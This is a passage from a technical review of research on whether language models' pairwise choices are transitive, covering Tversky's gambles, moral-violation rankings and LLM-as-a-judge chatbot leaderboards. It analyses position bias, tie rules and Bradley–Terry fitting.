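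Six of the violations occurred when the prompt gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign. They make up 6% of the Bayes factors for this wording, compared with 1% for the other five wordings together. Tversky's original gambles led to one violation, and the set with falling expected values led to four. Three more came from Tversky's second set, which the paper seems to misprint. It lists the chances as 8, 10, 12, 10 and 11 out of 24, but doubling Tversky's steps should give 14 and 16 for the last two. If the models saw the gambles as printed, the third gamble had a better chance and a bigger prize than the fourth and fifth, so some choices involved no trade-off.

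Seven of the 11 violations come from one model, so there is little evidence that chat training has a general effect. Song and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have made the chat and instruct models' answers more variable, but firmer answers are a likelier explanation, since they make the mixture inequality harder to satisfy. If a model answers each pair more randomly, its choice probabilities move towards 1/2, which can never make a model that fits the mixture violate it.

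### Why the mixture usually wins

Song and colleagues also report that the mixture condition usually had the higher Bayes factor for every model except Llama 3 70B Instruct.

Much of this follows from the arithmetic. With five options, the weak condition allows about 12% of all possible patterns of choice probabilities and the mixture about 5%, so under a uniform prior their Bayes factors cannot exceed roughly 8.5 and 20. A chooser whose answers fit both conditions comfortably will score more than twice as high on the mixture, whether or not it switches between rankings. Bayes factors are meant to be higher for the more specific prediction when the data fit it. A higher Bayes factor for the mixture is therefore not evidence that a model has several rankings and draws one at random.

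The same arithmetic makes "substantial" support for the mixture easy to get, because a Bayes factor of 3.16 requires only 16% of the posterior to satisfy the mixture's inequalities. A result counts as a violation only if the share satisfying the inequalities is below about 1.6% for the mixture, or 3.7% for the weak condition.

Perfectly consistent answers support the weak condition more strongly than the mixture condition, even though they fit both. Suppose a model always ranks A above B and B above C, and gives the same answer to each pair all 20 times. It satisfies the mixture condition because a fixed ranking is a mixture with all the weight on one ranking. But 20 answers leave a little uncertainty about each pair. The mixture inequality fails whenever the probability of choosing C over A is larger than the probabilities of choosing B over A and C over B combined, which is the case in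 about a quarter of the posterior. The mixture's Bayes factor is therefore 0.75 divided by its prior share of 2/3, or about 1.13, while the weak condition's is 1 divided by 3/4, or 1.33. The weak condition also has the higher Bayes factor with five options, where the mixture has to satisfy the inequality for ten sets of three at once.

Llama 3 70B Instruct may therefore have favoured the weak condition simply because it answered more decisively than the others. The paper reports violations and winners but not choice proportions, so this is a guess.

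### A model that ignores the gambles passes

A model that always answers "1" chooses each gamble ten times out of 20 in the pooled answers, which satisfies both conditions. The Bayes factor for the weak condition is exactly 1, which is inconclusive, because an even split gives no evidence about which gamble the model is more likely to choose. The Bayes factor for the mixture is about 19, close to the maximum, because probabilities of 1/2 are well inside the region the mixture allows. The model would therefore look like an excellent example of transitive preferences even though it has none.

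A model that picks "1" and "2" at random would probably get the same result. Song and colleagues reset the seed before every trial, so in standard software every question with the same seed is answered using the same random numbers. If the model's probability of saying "1" does not depend on the gambles, it will say "1" for the same seeds in both orders, and each gamble will again be chosen exactly ten times in total. Reusing the random numbers also makes the 20 answers per pair less independent than the Bayes factor assumes.

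Some of the base models may have been close to this. Before the researchers limited the answers to one token, the Llama 3 8B base model continued a prompt by choosing gamble 1, then gamble 2, then neither, and then writing that it couldn't choose.

Newer models can also have a strong position bias. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk, and to answer again in a single token. When the two portfolios were identical, nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, put an average of more than 95% of the probability on one of the two labels.

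Yet the same models had orderly preferences when the portfolios differed. They always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Buchanan and Foster also looked at sets of three portfolios in which the model preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, after correcting for position bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 also preferred the first to the third in 86% of these cases, and every other model did so in at least 95%, compared with the half expected from random choices. So position bias does not rule out an underlying order. The bias decides the answer mainly when the options are nearly equal, and neighbouring gambles in Tversky's original set differ by only 6 to 12 cents in expected value.

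Correcting for position bias by pooling the answers from both orders, as Song and colleagues did, can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model would choose A over B 73% of the time if position had no effect, which is a log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of 1. Suppose also that being listed first adds 5 to an option's log-odds. The model then picks A 99.8% of the time when A comes first and 1.8% of the time when it comes second. Pooling gives 50.8%, which is indistinguishable from indifference with 20 answers. Buchanan and Foster instead average the log-odds from the two orders, here 6 and −4, which gives the original log-odds of 1.

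### Newer models and reasoning

Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024, so the models tested are now old. They also had to answer in one token, so they couldn't work anything out first. A model that reasons before answering can write down the two multiplications needed to compare the expected values of two gambles.

In July 2026, Song and colleagues published a larger study using the same five sets and six wordings. They tested 20 models, adding newer ones from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Google, and read the choice probabilities directly from the first token. This time they reported "substantial and systematic transitivity violations in many models".

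The two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. With 20 answers per pair, a nearly indifferent model usually gets an inconclusive result on the weak condition. With exact probabilities, it passes or fails depending on whether each value is slightly above or below 1/2. If those small deviations were random, about 88% of five-gamble sets would violate the weak condition. So some of the violations in the new study could come from nearly indifferent models that the earlier test would not have counted as violating it. Ruling this out would require checking how far the cyclic probabilities are from 1/2.

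Neither study shows what reasoning would change. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared models that reason before answering with models that do not. It used its own questions about money and morality instead of Tversky's gambles, and scored transitivity as the share of triples with consistent answers. The reasoning models scored higher, but they could have done so just by being more decisive.

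Their experiments with gambles are more informative about the Llama results. Each question offered a choice between a gamble and a certain amount of money. The models that answered without reasoning often chose the gamble at nearly the same rate whatever its expected value. With reasoning switched on, the models' choices changed sharply when the gamble became worth more than the certain amount. This makes it more plausible that some one-token answers to Tversky's gambles depended little on the gambles themselves.

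It also suggests that a reasoning model would probably pass Tversky's test easily. If it multiplies each chance by its prize, it will rank the original gambles e, d, c, b, a and choose accordingly. But that would mostly show that the model can do arithmetic, and would be little evidence of whether it has a consistent order when there is no formula to apply. Moral choices are a better test of that. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the first-token method to them, though again only with reasoning switched off.

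## Moral principles compared in pairs by language models

Wasson and colleagues asked whether language models that choose between two wrongs follow any ranking of how bad those wrongs are. They tested five models and concluded that the choices often could not be placed on an ordinal scale, which only puts things in order. But cycles are rare in their data, and the bigger problem is that most of the rankings changed when the two options swapped places.

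Inconsistent moral judgments could matter in a model that selects military targets. Suppose three targets have equal military value. Attacking A would make civilians watch soldiers die, attacking B would damage an ally's tanks, and attacking C would destroy a religious site. A model might judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, and defend each judgment well. But these judgments form a cycle, so they can't all identify the lesser wrong.

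### Seven principles and 126 pairs

The options in the experiment were one-sentence descriptions of someone violating one of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. The principles come from Moral Foundations Theory, according to which people share a set of distinct moral concerns but weigh them differently. In one description, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, which violates physical care. In another, the US ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans, which violates loyalty.

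Wasson and colleagues arranged the descriptions in six blocks, from most to least severe according to human ratings. Each block had one violation of each principle, which gives 21 pairs per block and 126 in total. The model received two situations and had to reply with the number of the morally worse one, so P(A,B) here is the probability that it picks A as worse.

The researchers presented each pair in both orders, without repetitions, because they could read the probabilities from the model's first token. They kept the two orders separate, which gave 12 sets of 21 probabilities per model. These probabilities were exact, so the researchers could check each condition directly, without the Bayes factors used in the Llama study.

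The study tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning switched off. It left out Claude because Anthropic does not provide token probabilities. The study used only one wording of the question, and a model's first token can disagree with the answer it would give in a longer reply.

### Three tests, none of them the moderate or strong condition

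The first test, the "weak utility model", applies weak stochastic transitivity to all 35 triples in a set. It assumes that the language model has a single ranking and departs from it no more than half the time on any pair.

The "high certainty model" also assumes a single ranking, but the language model must follow it with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair. A chooser with P(A,B) = P(B,C) = 0.95 and P(A,C) = 0.91 passes this test but violates both moderate and strong stochastic transitivity. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85 for the same pairs satisfy both conditions but are too low to pass the test. The test is also stricter than the "high-certain" transitivity that Song and colleagues defined, which applies to a triple only if two of its probabilities are at least 0.9.

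The "general random utility model" is the mixture of rankings, in which answers can vary freely as long as each one follows some complete ranking. With seven options, the mixture inequality is no longer enough to show that such a mixture fits, so the researchers used a computer to check whether any weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduces all 21 probabilities.

The study therefore provides little evidence about the moderate and strong conditions, which in Si's classification belong to two other models of choice. Sets that pass the weak condition could pass or fail either of these.

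### Most sets have an order, and most of the rest nearly do

The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed each test. The last column gives the total number of triples whose majority choices form a cycle, counted from the violations Wasson and colleagues list.

| Model | Weak condition | 0.9 on every pair | Mixture of rankings | Cyclic triples (of 420) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
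| DeepSeek | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok | 7 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 39 of 2,100 |

Forty percent of the sets failed the weak condition, but a single cyclic triple is enough to fail a set, and 15 of the 24 failing sets had only one. Fewer than 2% of all triples were cyclic. If a coin flip decided the majority choice in each pair, 25% of triples would be cyclic and only about one set in 416 would pass. The models' choices are therefore much closer to a consistent ranking than to chance, even in the sets that no ranking fits exactly.

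Some of the cycles look systematic. In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both had a cycle among the same three violations in both presentation orders: a staff member interrupts the mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general says he would never buy an American product. If the cycles came from small random deviations around 1/2, they would be unlikely to fall on the same triple out of 35 four times.

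All 13 sets that fit a mixture of rankings also satisfied the weak condition, so there is no sign of a model switching between rankings in the way that produces Condorcet's paradox. Another 23 sets satisfied the weak condition but did not fit a mixture. This can happen when a model is certain about most pairs and slightly less certain about one. For example, if P(A,B) = P(B,C) = 1 and P(A,C) = 0.95, the order is clear, but the mixture inequality narrowly fails. The one Llama 4 set that passed the 0.9 test failed the mixture test.

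Some of these failures may be tiny. The computer check allows for a small numerical error, but the manuscript has a placeholder where the size of that allowance should be, and it reports the results only as pass or fail.

### When the two situations swap places

Wasson and colleagues compared the results from the two presentation orders for each model and block. The ranking or the list of cyclic triples differed between the orders in 26 of 30 cases. In eight cases the set satisfied weak stochastic transitivity under only one of the orders, and in five it fitted a mixture under only one.

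The figure of 26 includes some trivial changes. In the first block, GPT-5.2 only swapped authority and sanctity, which were adjacent. Grok's ranking in the same block was completely reversed, except that emotional care stayed just ahead of authority. In the original order, it ranked the violations, from worst to least bad, as liberty, physical care, fairness, sanctity, emotional care, authority, loyalty. In the reversed order, it ranked them as loyalty, emotional care, authority, sanctity, fairness, physical care, liberty.

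These reversals are concentrated in three models: Llama 4, Gemini and Grok. Physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings. It came fifth or lower in the other eight, which are all of the reversed-order rankings that those three models produced.

Simple position bias does not explain this well. If the researchers always listed the principles in the same sequence, a model that always answered "1" would pass all three tests, and its ranking would reverse when the order changed. But it would also give the same ranking in every block, and these models did not. Grok put liberty first in the first block and third in the fourth, and the reversed rankings put it last and third from last.

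A recording error that credited the reversed answers to the wrong situations would produce mirror images more directly. But it should also have distorted the averages over both orders, and for Gemini and Grok those averages look much like GPT-5.2's. The researchers have published the probabilities, so others can check. The pass counts in the table would be the same either way, because reversing every preference turns a ranking into the opposite ranking and a cycle into the opposite cycle.

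### Averaging can hide cycles and create them

Studies of moral judgment often average answers over items or presentation orders before analysing them. To test the effect of averaging, Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles and ran the tests again. After averaging, four of the five models satisfied weak stochastic transitivity and passed the mixture test, though none passed the 0.9 test. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini passed the mixture test on its averaged probabilities after failing it in all 12 of its separate sets.

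Suppose P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(A,C) are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 in one presentation order and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 in the other. Neither set can come from a mixture of rankings, but their averages, which are all 0.5, can. The opposite can't happen with this test, because averaging sets that each fit a mixture always gives a set that fits one too.

Weak stochastic transitivity, however, can hold in every set of choices and still fail in their average. In one example, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set follows a ranking, but the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Something similar seems to have happened with Llama 4. Its averaged choices contain 11 cyclic triples, although none of its individual sets had more than five.

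The authors call the averaged order an artifact and report that it matched none of the individual sets. That is wrong for GPT-5.2, which gave exactly its averaged ranking in the fourth block, in both orders. It also put loyalty last in nine of its ten rankings, so its average summarises a pattern in the individual rankings. The authors' criticism is much stronger for Gemini.

Even a genuine averaged ranking may not be a ranking of principles. Within a block, the human severity ratings differ by as much as 1.4 points on a five-point scale. Averaged over the six blocks, these ratings put physical care and sanctity at the top and authority and loyalty at the bottom, as GPT-5.2 and Gemini do. A model could produce this result by judging how bad each act is, without any general preference between principles such as loyalty and sanctity. Wasson and colleagues accept that severity may have affected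 the rankings, and they did not check whether the models would assign the descriptions to the same principles.

### The comparison with people

The design follows *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, a 2025 study of human participants by Michel Regenwetter, Brittney Currie and others. Currie also worked on the language model study. All 28 participants' choices were consistent with the weak condition and with a mixture of rankings. A version that allowed only small error rates did poorly, and a Bayesian comparison favoured the mixture.

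People therefore seem more orderly than the models, but the two studies used different standards. The human test allows for sampling error, whereas the models' probabilities were exact, so even a tiny violation could make a model fail.

Wasson and colleagues also cite the human study as an example of research that aggregates responses. If the study did aggregate them, it is more comparable to the models' averaged choices, which give nearly the same results. When choices are averaged, four of the five models fit weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture, and none strictly follows a single ranking. Averaging may have created some of the order in the human data too.

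### From a consistent ranking to moral competence

Wasson and colleagues take their idea of moral competence from a 2026 paper in *Nature* by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, explains that a model performs well morally if it gives appropriate answers, but is competent only if it bases them on morally relevant considerations. The transitivity study treats the ability to weigh wrongs against each other as one part of competence, and assumes that this requires, at minimum, ranking them in a consistent order.

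Someone who consistently judged a joke about one's country to be worse than cruelty to animals, and ranked everything else just as perversely, would pass all three tests. So would a program that always picked the longer sentence. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, and neither of these choosers would meet that definition. The transitivity study claims only that an order is necessary, and acknowledges that a process without any moral content could produce one.

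A chooser with several defensible rankings may pass or fail, depending on the test and on how it uses the rankings. If it draws one at random for each question, it passes the mixture test by definition, but it may fail the weak condition and will usually fail the 0.9 test. The authors reply that the right test depends on the setting. A system that serves many people should perhaps accommodate several moral outlooks, which the mixture test can measure, while one that follows a protocol in high-stakes decisions should apply a single ranking firmly.

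This reply doesn't cover a chooser that follows the majority of its rankings on each pair. If it finds the three rankings from Condorcet's paradox (ABC, BCA and CAB) equally defensible, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A every time. It then fails all three tests, even though it bases every choice on defensible moral views.

Some values may also be impossible to compare. Suppose A is a slightly worse act of cruelty than C, and B is an act of disloyalty that the chooser cannot compare with either. If forced to answer, the chooser always picks A over C but chooses at random when B is involved, so it picks C over B half the time and B over A half the time. The weak condition then requires it to pick C over A at least half the time, which it never does. This chooser still passes the mixture test.

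These cases weaken the paper's claim that without a possible ranking "no attribution of moral weighing is warranted". A cycle rules out weighing on one fixed scale, but there are other ways to weigh. According to the blog post *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, the philosopher Larry Temkin goes further and argues that moral intuitions are commonly intransitive, so we have to give up either transitivity or some strong intuitions. The post replies that moral judgment is too noisy for such fine detail to be trustworthy. That is a reason to doubt Temkin's examples and also not to read much into one cyclic triple out of 35.

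If the order reversals in Gemini, Grok and Llama 4 are real, they count against these models' competence more than the cycles do, because the order of two acts in a prompt has no moral relevance. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the *Nature* paper, wants tests that vary both relevant and irrelevant details of a case, since deceit is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. Rankings can legitimately differ between blocks, however, because the acts are different. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, a study of human judgments about sacrificing civilians in war, also allows preference orders to vary with context.

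## A GPT-4 judge comparing chatbot answers

Developers often ask one language model which of two others gave the better answer, because human ratings are slow and expensive. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested whether two such judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, put chatbot answers in a consistent order. They concluded that the judges' preferences are non-transitive, and that this makes chatbot rankings unreliable. But true preference cycles were rare even in these older models, and rankings can also shift when a judge is perfectly consistent.

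### Why a single baseline needs the strong condition

The study used AlpacaEval, a benchmark with 805 instructions that range from information searches to coding problems. Each chatbot answers every instruction, and the judge compares each answer with that of a fixed baseline model, GPT-4-Turbo. The leaderboard ranks the chatbots by their win rates against this baseline. The judge never compares two ranked chatbots directly, so the ranking is correct only if the chatbot that does better against the baseline is also the better of the two.

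This assumption can fail even when there are no cycles. Suppose A beats B on 60% of instructions, B beats the baseline X on 80%, and A beats X on 70%. These win rates satisfy the weak and moderate conditions and give the order A, B, X. But B has the higher win rate against X, so the leaderboard puts B first.

The strong condition rules this out. If A wins at least half of its comparisons with B, then A must do at least as well as B against any baseline X. When B wins at least half the time against X, this follows from applying the condition to A, B and X. When X usually beats both, applying the condition to X, A and B makes P(X,B) at least as large as P(X,A), which is the same result. In the remaining case, A wins at least half the time against X and B doesn't, so A does better than B.

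If A does better than B against one baseline but worse against another, the win rates violate the strong condition, whichever of A and B wins their direct comparison.

### Two measures of non-transitivity

For each instruction, the judge sees two answers and replies with a single token that identifies the better one. Xu and colleagues set the temperature to 0, took the choice probability from the token probabilities, and averaged it over both orders of the answers, with two calls per order.

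Their simpler measure is the percentage of instructions on which the judge's preferences among three chatbots' answers are non-transitive. They count any probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie and require ties to be transitive too, so the measure covers more than cycles. The three pairs can produce 27 combinations of wins, losses and ties, of which 14 are non-transitive. Two of those 14 are cycles, and the other 12 include at least one tie. For example, A may tie with B and B with C, while A beats C.

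A perfectly ordered judge can produce that pattern. If P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both 0.52, the Bradley–Terry model gives P(A,C) = 0.54. Two of these probabilities count as ties and the other as a win, so the instruction counts as non-transitive even though the judge satisfies the strong condition. (The preprint's list of the 14 combinations also includes two that are transitive, such as B over A, A over C and B over C. This must be a misprint, because the reported rates are too low to include them.)

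The other measure, the soft non-transitivity deviation, takes the size of the probabilities into account. It predicts each one from the other two, using the fact that log-odds add up in the Bradley–Terry model. If s_AB is the log-odds of A over B, it should equal s_AC − s_BC, so the predicted probability is

P̂(A,B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_AC − s_BC)).

The measure then compares each prediction with the observed probability, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two probabilities p and q, this is

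JSD(p,q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2, where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The divergence is 0 if p and q are equal and reaches its maximum, about 0.69 with natural logarithms, if one is 0 and the other is 1. The deviation for an instruction is the average of the three divergences. Here is the calculation for a judge with probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85:

| Pair | Observed | Predicted from the other two pairs | Divergence |
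|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.70 | 0.586 | 0.0071 |
| B over C | 0.80 | 0.708 | 0.0057 |
| A over C | 0.85 | 0.903 | 0.0033 |

The average is about 0.005. This judge satisfies the strong condition, since 0.85 is larger than both 0.7 and 0.8, but its deviation is above zero. When no probability is 0 or 1, the deviation is zero only if the judge fits Bradley–Terry exactly, so a positive deviation does not show that a judge violates any form of stochastic transitivity.

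The preprint omits the minus sign in the exponent of the prediction formula. In the example, this would predict 0.414 for P(A,B) instead of 0.586, turning A's expected win into a loss. The preprint's appendix starts from the correct Bradley–Terry formula but then repeats the mistake. The conference version appears to correct it. The calculations almost certainly used the right sign, because Xu and colleagues report an average divergence of only 0.0004 for the overall win rates of 20 chatbots. With the sign reversed, the divergence for a single chatbot with a correctly predicted win rate of 70% would be about 0.08.

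### Most of the non-transitive results involve ties

Xu and colleagues chose four sets of three chatbots with different gaps in their AlpacaEval win rates. The table shows the percentage of instructions that count as non-transitive, first with the tie rule and then without it. Without the rule, the remaining cases are essentially cycles in majority choices, which violate weak stochastic transitivity.

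| Chatbots compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (both gaps large) | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (first two close) | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
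| Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 of March 2023 (all close) | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, non-transitive results were most common when all three chatbots were close in quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate stayed between about 21% and 23% regardless of the quality gaps. Both judges produced very few cycles, compared with the 25% expected if coin flips decided each comparison. The large difference between the judges' non-transitivity rates comes from ties, so it is weak evidence that more capable judges have more transitive preferences.

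Even rare cycles can affect many inputs when there are many options to compare. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, by Gupta and Kumar, reports average transitivity violation rates of 0.8% to 4.1% for LLM judges of summaries, but 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle.

GPT-3.5-Turbo has so many ties because of its position bias. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the answers reversed its preference on at least one of the three pairs, so averaging over both orders puts most of its choice probabilities close to 1/2. The small differences that remain contain almost no cycles. Xu and colleagues suspect that these differences come from other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, which would produce a consistent order. The differences could also come from a real preference for better answers, which averaging can nearly erase when position bias is strong.

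The soft deviation seems to contradict this, since it is about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and only 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo. If all three averaged probabilities are close to 1/2, the Bradley–Terry predictions are too, and the deviation should be near zero. The likely explanation is that the formula averages the divergences from the two orders instead of the probabilities, so position bias doesn't cancel out. For example, a judge with no preference between the answers might give 98% to whichever comes first. If A is listed before B, B before C, and A before C, all three probabilities are 0.98 and the deviation is about 0.12. Averaging the probabilities over both orders first would make it exactly zero. Much of GPT-3.5-Turbo's high score may therefore be position bias.

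Xu and colleagues later repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and with 200 prompts from another benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto. The soft deviation was again generally larger for closely matched chatbots, except with GPT-3.5-Turbo. With the tie rule, GPT-4o-mini's rate on AlpacaEval was between 3.35% and 3.98% for all four sets of chatbots.

### Separating position bias from other causes

To find out how much position bias contributes, Xu and colleagues called an instruction consistent if the judge's preference on each of the three pairs was the same in both orders, and ambiguous otherwise. For the three closest chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo gave non-transitive results on one of 217 consistent instructions and 67 of 588 ambiguous ones. They concluded that position bias is an important cause but not the only one. The other cause, they argue, is that the judge's criteria may conflict when answers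 are similar in quality, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The evidence for this other cause is weak. Across all four sets of chatbots, only two of GPT-4-Turbo's 180 non-transitive results came from consistent instructions. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of position bias, because swapping two answers is most likely to reverse a preference when the answers are nearly equal. Nearly equal answers produce more ties, and therefore more non-transitive results, even without position bias. The same problem affects the paper's finding that non-transitivity becomes more common as the judge's probabilities differ more between the two orders.

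Xu and colleagues' other experiment is more informative because it changes only how they handle the order of the two answers. They compared averaging over both orders with using one order at random for each comparison. Averaging reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive results on ambiguous instructions by 17% to 44%, but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. They warn that averaging may backfire with judges that have a strong position bias.

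But this increase also comes from the tie rule, since averaging turns many of GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices into ties. Without the rule, GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices in a single random order produce cycles on 151 to 164 of the 805 instructions, not far below the 201 expected from coin flips. Averaging reduces this to 16 or fewer. For GPT-4-Turbo, the number falls from between 40 and 73 to between 2 and 23. Position bias therefore causes most of the cycles in a single random order for both judges.

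They also tried different prompts with the three closest chatbots. Giving GPT-4-Turbo a checklist of criteria made almost no difference. Asking it to explain its reasoning before choosing increased the number of consistent instructions from 217 to 301, but also increased the number of cycles from 23 to 47. This may be partly an effect of the measurement. Once a judge has written out its reasoning, it usually gives its final token a probability close to 1. If it reaches opposite verdicts in the two orders, the average probability across them is almost exactly 1/2, and tiny differences determine whether it is above or below 1/2.

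### Rankings that change with the baseline

Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo compare all 20 chatbots with one another. When they averaged the win rates over both orders and all instructions, none of the 1,140 possible triples formed a majority cycle. When they used a single random order, one triple did, made up of Qwen1.5 72B, Yi 34B and Claude 3 Opus, which are almost tied in the averaged results.

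They then used each chatbot in turn as the baseline, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the chatbots had the same position in every ranking, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. For example, GPT-4o ranked above GPT-4-Turbo when the baseline was Llama 3 70B, with win rates of 68% and 67%, but below it when the baseline was Claude 3 Opus, with win rates of 68% and 72%. These win rates violate the strong condition, although they fit a single majority order.

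However, the changes are small. In the published matrix for 11 of the chatbots, every reversal of the usual order is between chatbots of similar quality, and by only one percentage point. With 805 instructions, a win rate of about 70% has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so some of these reversals might disappear with a different set of instructions. Counting unchanged positions also makes the rankings look less stable than they are, because one swap between neighbours moves two chatbots.

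Xu and colleagues attribute the changes to the judge's non-transitive preferences on individual instructions. But a transitive judge can produce them too, if the chatbots have different strengths. Suppose half the instructions are about coding, where the judge always ranks the answers A, X, B, Y from best to worst, and half are about writing, where the order is always B, Y, A, X. With X as the baseline, A wins every comparison and B wins half. With Y as the baseline, B wins every comparison and A wins half. The baseline therefore determines whether A or B ranks higher, even though the judge's preferences are transitive on every instruction. Averaging win rates over instructions mixes the two rankings, and a mixture of rankings can violate strong stochastic transitivity.

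### Why a Bradley–Terry fit helps when the model is wrong

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every chatbot with every other. They use the results to fit a Bradley–Terry score for each chatbot. To measure the improvement, they compared the resulting ranking with one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous chatbot answers. The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, rose from 95.0% for AlpacaEval to 96.4% for the round robin.

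Both figures include a correction for the judge's preference for longer answers, which raises the correlations much more than the round-robin tournament does. Without the correction, the correlations are 81.4% for AlpacaEval and 85.4% for the round robin. The rise from 95.0% to 96.4% reflects a small change in the ranking of 20 chatbots. About two thirds of the rise comes from one chatbot, Qwen1.5 72B, which moved from 7th place to 9th, closer to its 11th place in Chatbot Arena. Of the 190 pairs of chatbots, the round robin puts 177 in the same order as the human votes, compared with 173 for AlpacaEval.

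It may seem odd that fitting a Bradley–Terry model improves a ranking when the data violate it. Xu and colleagues argue that the violations are mild enough for the model to be sufficient. There is also a mathematical reason, which does not depend on how large the violations are. In a full round robin with the same number of comparisons for every pair, the best-fitting scores β satisfy

Σ_j P(i,j) = Σ_j 1 / (1 + e^−(β_i − β_j))

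for every chatbot i, where the sums run over all chatbots and a comparison with itself counts as 1/2. The left side is the sum of chatbot i's win rates, and the right side increases with its score. The Bradley–Terry ranking is therefore the same as a ranking by average win rate, whether or not the model is true.

So the improvement comes from using more opponents. An unusually good or bad result against one opponent affects the average much less, and 19 times as many judgments per chatbot reduce random error. The fit gives each chatbot only one score, so it can't represent the non-transitivity in the data, although Xu and colleagues say in their conclusion that their method captures it. For future work, they suggest models that give each chatbot several scores.

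The new ranking still depends on the choice of opponents. In the coding and writing example, A and B have the same average win rate when X and Y are the only other chatbots. Adding a near-copy of X would put A ahead, and adding a near-copy of Y would put B ahead.

A full round robin also requires many comparisons. To add a chatbot to a leaderboard of 20, it must be compared with all 20 on every instruction. Xu and colleagues therefore offer a scheme that needs fewer comparisons, based on Swiss-system tournaments, which pair players with similar results. The new chatbot first faces a random opponent and receives a provisional Bradley–Terry score. It then faces whichever remaining opponent has the closest score, and the scheme updates its score after each comparison. The number of opponents grows with the logarithm of the leaderboard's size, so a leaderboard of 20 requires only five.

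The Bradley–Terry assumption matters more here because the scores must replace the comparisons that the scheme skips. The scheme also concentrates on closely matched chatbots, for which GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were least transitive. In tests with up to 20 chatbots and no length correction, its rankings still agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from the full round robin.

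## Ties, close pairs and cycles in later studies of language model judges

Later studies of language model judges report inconsistency rates from under 1% to more than 80%. These studies differ in both their judges and their methods. Some allow ties and others don't, and some count triples of answers while others count larger sets, individual answers or whole documents.

### How a tie rule creates violations

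Many experimenters guard against position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and recording a tie if the verdict changes. Like Xu and colleagues' rule for probabilities near 1/2, this rule can produce violations of transitivity even when the judge has a consistent ranking of the answers.

Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for answers A, B and C, except that being listed first adds 1.5 to an answer's log-odds. Between A and B, the log-odds for A are 2.5 when A comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. The verdict changes with the order, so the experimenter records a tie. The same happens with B and C. Between A and C, the log-odds for A are 3.5 and 0.5, so A wins in both orders. The recorded results are therefore that A ties B, B ties C, and A beats C, which is a contradiction if a tie means that two answers are equally good.

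Whether this pattern breaks any of the three conditions depends on the choice probabilities behind the ties. If each tie stands for a probability of exactly 1/2, the pattern breaks all three. P(C,B) and P(B,A) are then both 1/2, so each condition requires P(C,A) to be at least 1/2, but A usually beats C. But in the example, the probabilities at temperature 1, averaged over both orders, are 0.65 for A over B, 0.65 for B over C and 0.80 for A over C, which satisfy all three conditions. At temperature 0, the same judge splits its answers evenly on the two close pairs, so it fails the weak condition.

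*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) attributes 85–90% of transitivity violations to ties, citing *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025). In their discussion, Wang and colleagues say only that most of the inconsistencies come from ties, and they give the breakdown in a chart. The true share may be higher, because they classify a triple as circular if A beats B, B beats C and A ties C, even though it contains a tie.

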